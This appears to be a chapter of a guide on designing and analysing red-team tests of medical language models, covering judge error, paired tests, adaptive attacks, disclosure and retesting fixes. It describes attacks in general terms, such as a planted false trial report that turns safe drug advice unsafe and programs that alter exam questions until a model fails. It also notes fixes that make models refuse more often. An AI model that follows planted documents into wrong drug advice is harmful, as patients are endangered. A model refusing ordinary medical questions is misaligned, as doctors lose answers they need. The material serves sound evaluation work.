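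Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 690 medical scenarios in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*. Clinicians found a similar blind spot in the automated judge, which gave too much credit to answers whose kind tone hid a missing safety step. Average scores also hid failures. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario. The ranking of models deserves some caution because the researchers work for the company John Snow Labs and their judge, GPT-5, was also one of the models tested.

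*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a judge's errors can make the worse of two models look better if the same error rates are used for both. The correction formula divides by the gap between the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, so a small gap magnifies any mistake in those rates. On biology questions, one judge's gap was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3.

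The same thing could happen within a paired test. Suppose a manipulation causes no harm but makes safe answers longer, which raises the judge's false-positive rate from 24% to 30%. The judge would flag about 35% of the manipulated answers. Correcting that figure with the old error rates would give 17%, almost double the true 9%. The team should therefore have people grade a sample from both halves of the test.

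### What pairing gains

Suppose people have graded all the answers to 200 questions about the pregnancy drug. Ten answers were unsafe without the false report and 20 with it.

| | Unsafe with the report | Safe with the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe without it | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe without it | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

A tester might compare the totals, 10 and 20, as if they came from two unrelated sets of questions. A standard test then gives a P value of about 0.06, which many researchers would call inconclusive.

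Comparing the same answers in pairs gives stronger evidence because it excludes differences between questions that have nothing to do with the report. Of the 14 answers that changed, 12 became unsafe and 2 became safe. If the report had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, as with 14 coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then be 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 2¹⁴, or about 0.013. This calculation is called an exact McNemar test.

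The team should then read the 12 answers. If nine of them concern early pregnancy, the real target may be narrower than the team thought. The team would need new questions to confirm this, because anyone who looks at enough subgroups will find a pattern in one of them. A team that tests 20 drugs and treats any P value below 0.05 as a discovery could expect about one false alarm even if nobody had interfered with anything.

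### When nothing fails

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. The table gives one-sided 95% limits, the highest true rates that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time.

| Attempts, all safe | True failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a behaviour never appears in *n* attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large. In the hidden-instruction test with 12 patients, Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. A model that recommended it 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of refusing all three times.

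The limits assume that the attempts are independent and drawn from the situations the team cares about. Asking one question 300 times shows how the model handles that question, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a different patient's question.

### An attacker who keeps trying

The tests described so far use a fixed list of cases. An adaptive test changes its attack in response to the model's answers, as a determined attacker would. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes one called DAS, which was used to test 16 models on medical exam questions. Each model was tested on 100 questions that it had already answered correctly. An attacking program altered each question for up to five rounds and stopped as soon as the model gave a wrong answer. It overturned 94% of the correct answers. Even the most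 resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions.

Part of that figure comes from making repeated attempts. If each alteration had an independent 43% chance of working, five rounds would also give a 94% success rate.

The alterations also differ in how realistic they are. Pan and colleagues rate two of the six as highly plausible in practice: hints that favour a wrong answer, such as a colleague's opinion, and impossible values, such as a mistyped laboratory result. The most effective alteration reversed the question, for example by asking which options were *not* the best treatment. It succeeded 60% of the time on average, but the researchers rate its plausibility as low. The model failed if it missed any option that fitted the reversed question.

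The researchers had also changed the exam's instructions to say that more than one option could be correct. That change alone cut three models' scores by more than 35%, so it may have contributed to their later failures.

A second test in the same paper is more convincing. It used 192 open-ended health cases and the six models that did best on them, and allowed only one alteration per case, chosen from the three more realistic kinds. In 76% of cases on average, the models broke a safety or quality criterion that they had met before the alteration. However, the attacking program chose which criterion to target. A control with harmless rewording would show how many of these failures came from the change in wording alone.

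The success rate after many attempts is the right one to measure for a fraudster with a stack of stolen cards, who can retry until something works. It doesn't measure the risk to a patient who asks one ordinary question. Someone planting a document falls in between, because they may get only one chance with a hospital's system but could practise on a similar public model first.

Testers can serve all these purposes by reporting the success rate after one attempt, after two, and so on. In Pan and colleagues' results, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 often failed at the first alteration, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 usually failed only after the program had combined several alterations. The final rates alone would understate that difference.

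Fixed tests are useful for before-and-after comparisons, but developers can train models on published questions, so a good score may reflect memorised answers. Adaptive tests partly avoid this problem and can be cheap. Pan and colleagues spent about $8 to $12 to attack 100 exam questions. Their results were fairly stable: three full runs against OpenAI's o3 gave an average success rate of 77.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

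### Comparing one test with another

Once a team publishes a success rate, other people will compare it with their own. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study by Huang and colleagues that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The two rates aren't comparable because the new attack got 392 responses to each harmful request and counted as successful if the most promising one was harmful, while the older attack got only one response.

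One study attacked Llama 2 just by repeating plain harmful requests 50 times each with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of 17 specialised attacks in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. A team that reports a new attack should therefore check that it beats simple repetition.

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. For example, two systems might each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge might be 80% accurate on both. If it misses more harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags more safe answers from the second, it could report harmful-answer rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

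A useful report would state who the attacker is, how many cases the team ran, how many attempts it allowed per case and what counted as success. It would also give the judge's error rates for each system and method, and the number of answers that changed in each direction.

### Publishing without handing out the attack

Paschali and colleagues published their radiology dictionary, code and prompts, Pan and colleagues published their attack-search program and much of their data, and Balazadeh and colleagues printed the workshop's prompts. The dictionary and the workshop prompts pose little danger, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that "severe" can replace "mild", and a well-meaning doctor might type the workshop prompts anyway. The attack-search program is more useful to an attacker, but publishing it also lets other researchers check the results.

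If a document reliably makes one hospital's summariser recommend the wrong drug, anyone could reuse it until the hospital fixes the problem. The team should therefore give the full evidence privately to the hospital and the software's developer, and agree with them on a date for publication. The public version can describe the harm, the access an attacker would need, the general method and the results. For example, it can report that an invented trial report changed 12 of 200 answers from safe to unsafe, but leave out the report's text and the source through which it reached the summariser.

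Withholding the full material makes the finding harder for others to verify, but the team can reduce that problem by letting a few independent reviewers see it in confidence. If the operator refuses to act, the team can still warn users about the risk without publishing the working document.

Another reason to keep some test cases private is that, if the team publishes all of them, a developer could train the model on exactly those questions. The next test would then show an improvement that doesn't extend to other patients.

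### Testing the fix

Some failures disappear without a fix. Two to four months after the 2024 workshop, Balazadeh and colleagues repeated the prompts. In 27 of 37 attempts, the model that had originally failed did so again in the same way. The other ten failures did not recur, perhaps because the developers had updated the models or because the answers varied by chance. If the team reruns only its 12 failures after a fix, it may credit the fix with changes like these. It should rerun the old version alongside the new one, using all 200 pairs.

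A retest after a fix also needs new pairs with different wording and different false reports, because the fix may block only the example the developers saw. Even if none of the original 12 cases fails again, the true failure rate for cases of that kind could still be as high as 22%.

A fix that works for one model may not work for another. Yu and colleagues told models that they could express uncertainty about conflicting evidence. According to the automated judge, this cut dangerous recommendations by 48% for Qwen2.5-7B but increased them by 20% for Llama 3 8B. Human graders confirmed the improvement for Qwen but put it at 33%.

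Failures also vary between models. In the workshop replication, GPT-4o reproduced only 4 of the 14 failures that participants had found in other models, while Gemini 1.5 Flash reproduced 16 of 22. A hospital that switches models therefore can't rely on its old list of failures and should look for new ones.

The clean half of each pair shows the side effects of the fix. When Yu and colleagues instructed models to reconcile the evidence before answering, all of them refused more often. A summariser that refused every question about pregnancy would pass the safety test, but doctors would have to look elsewhere for answers.
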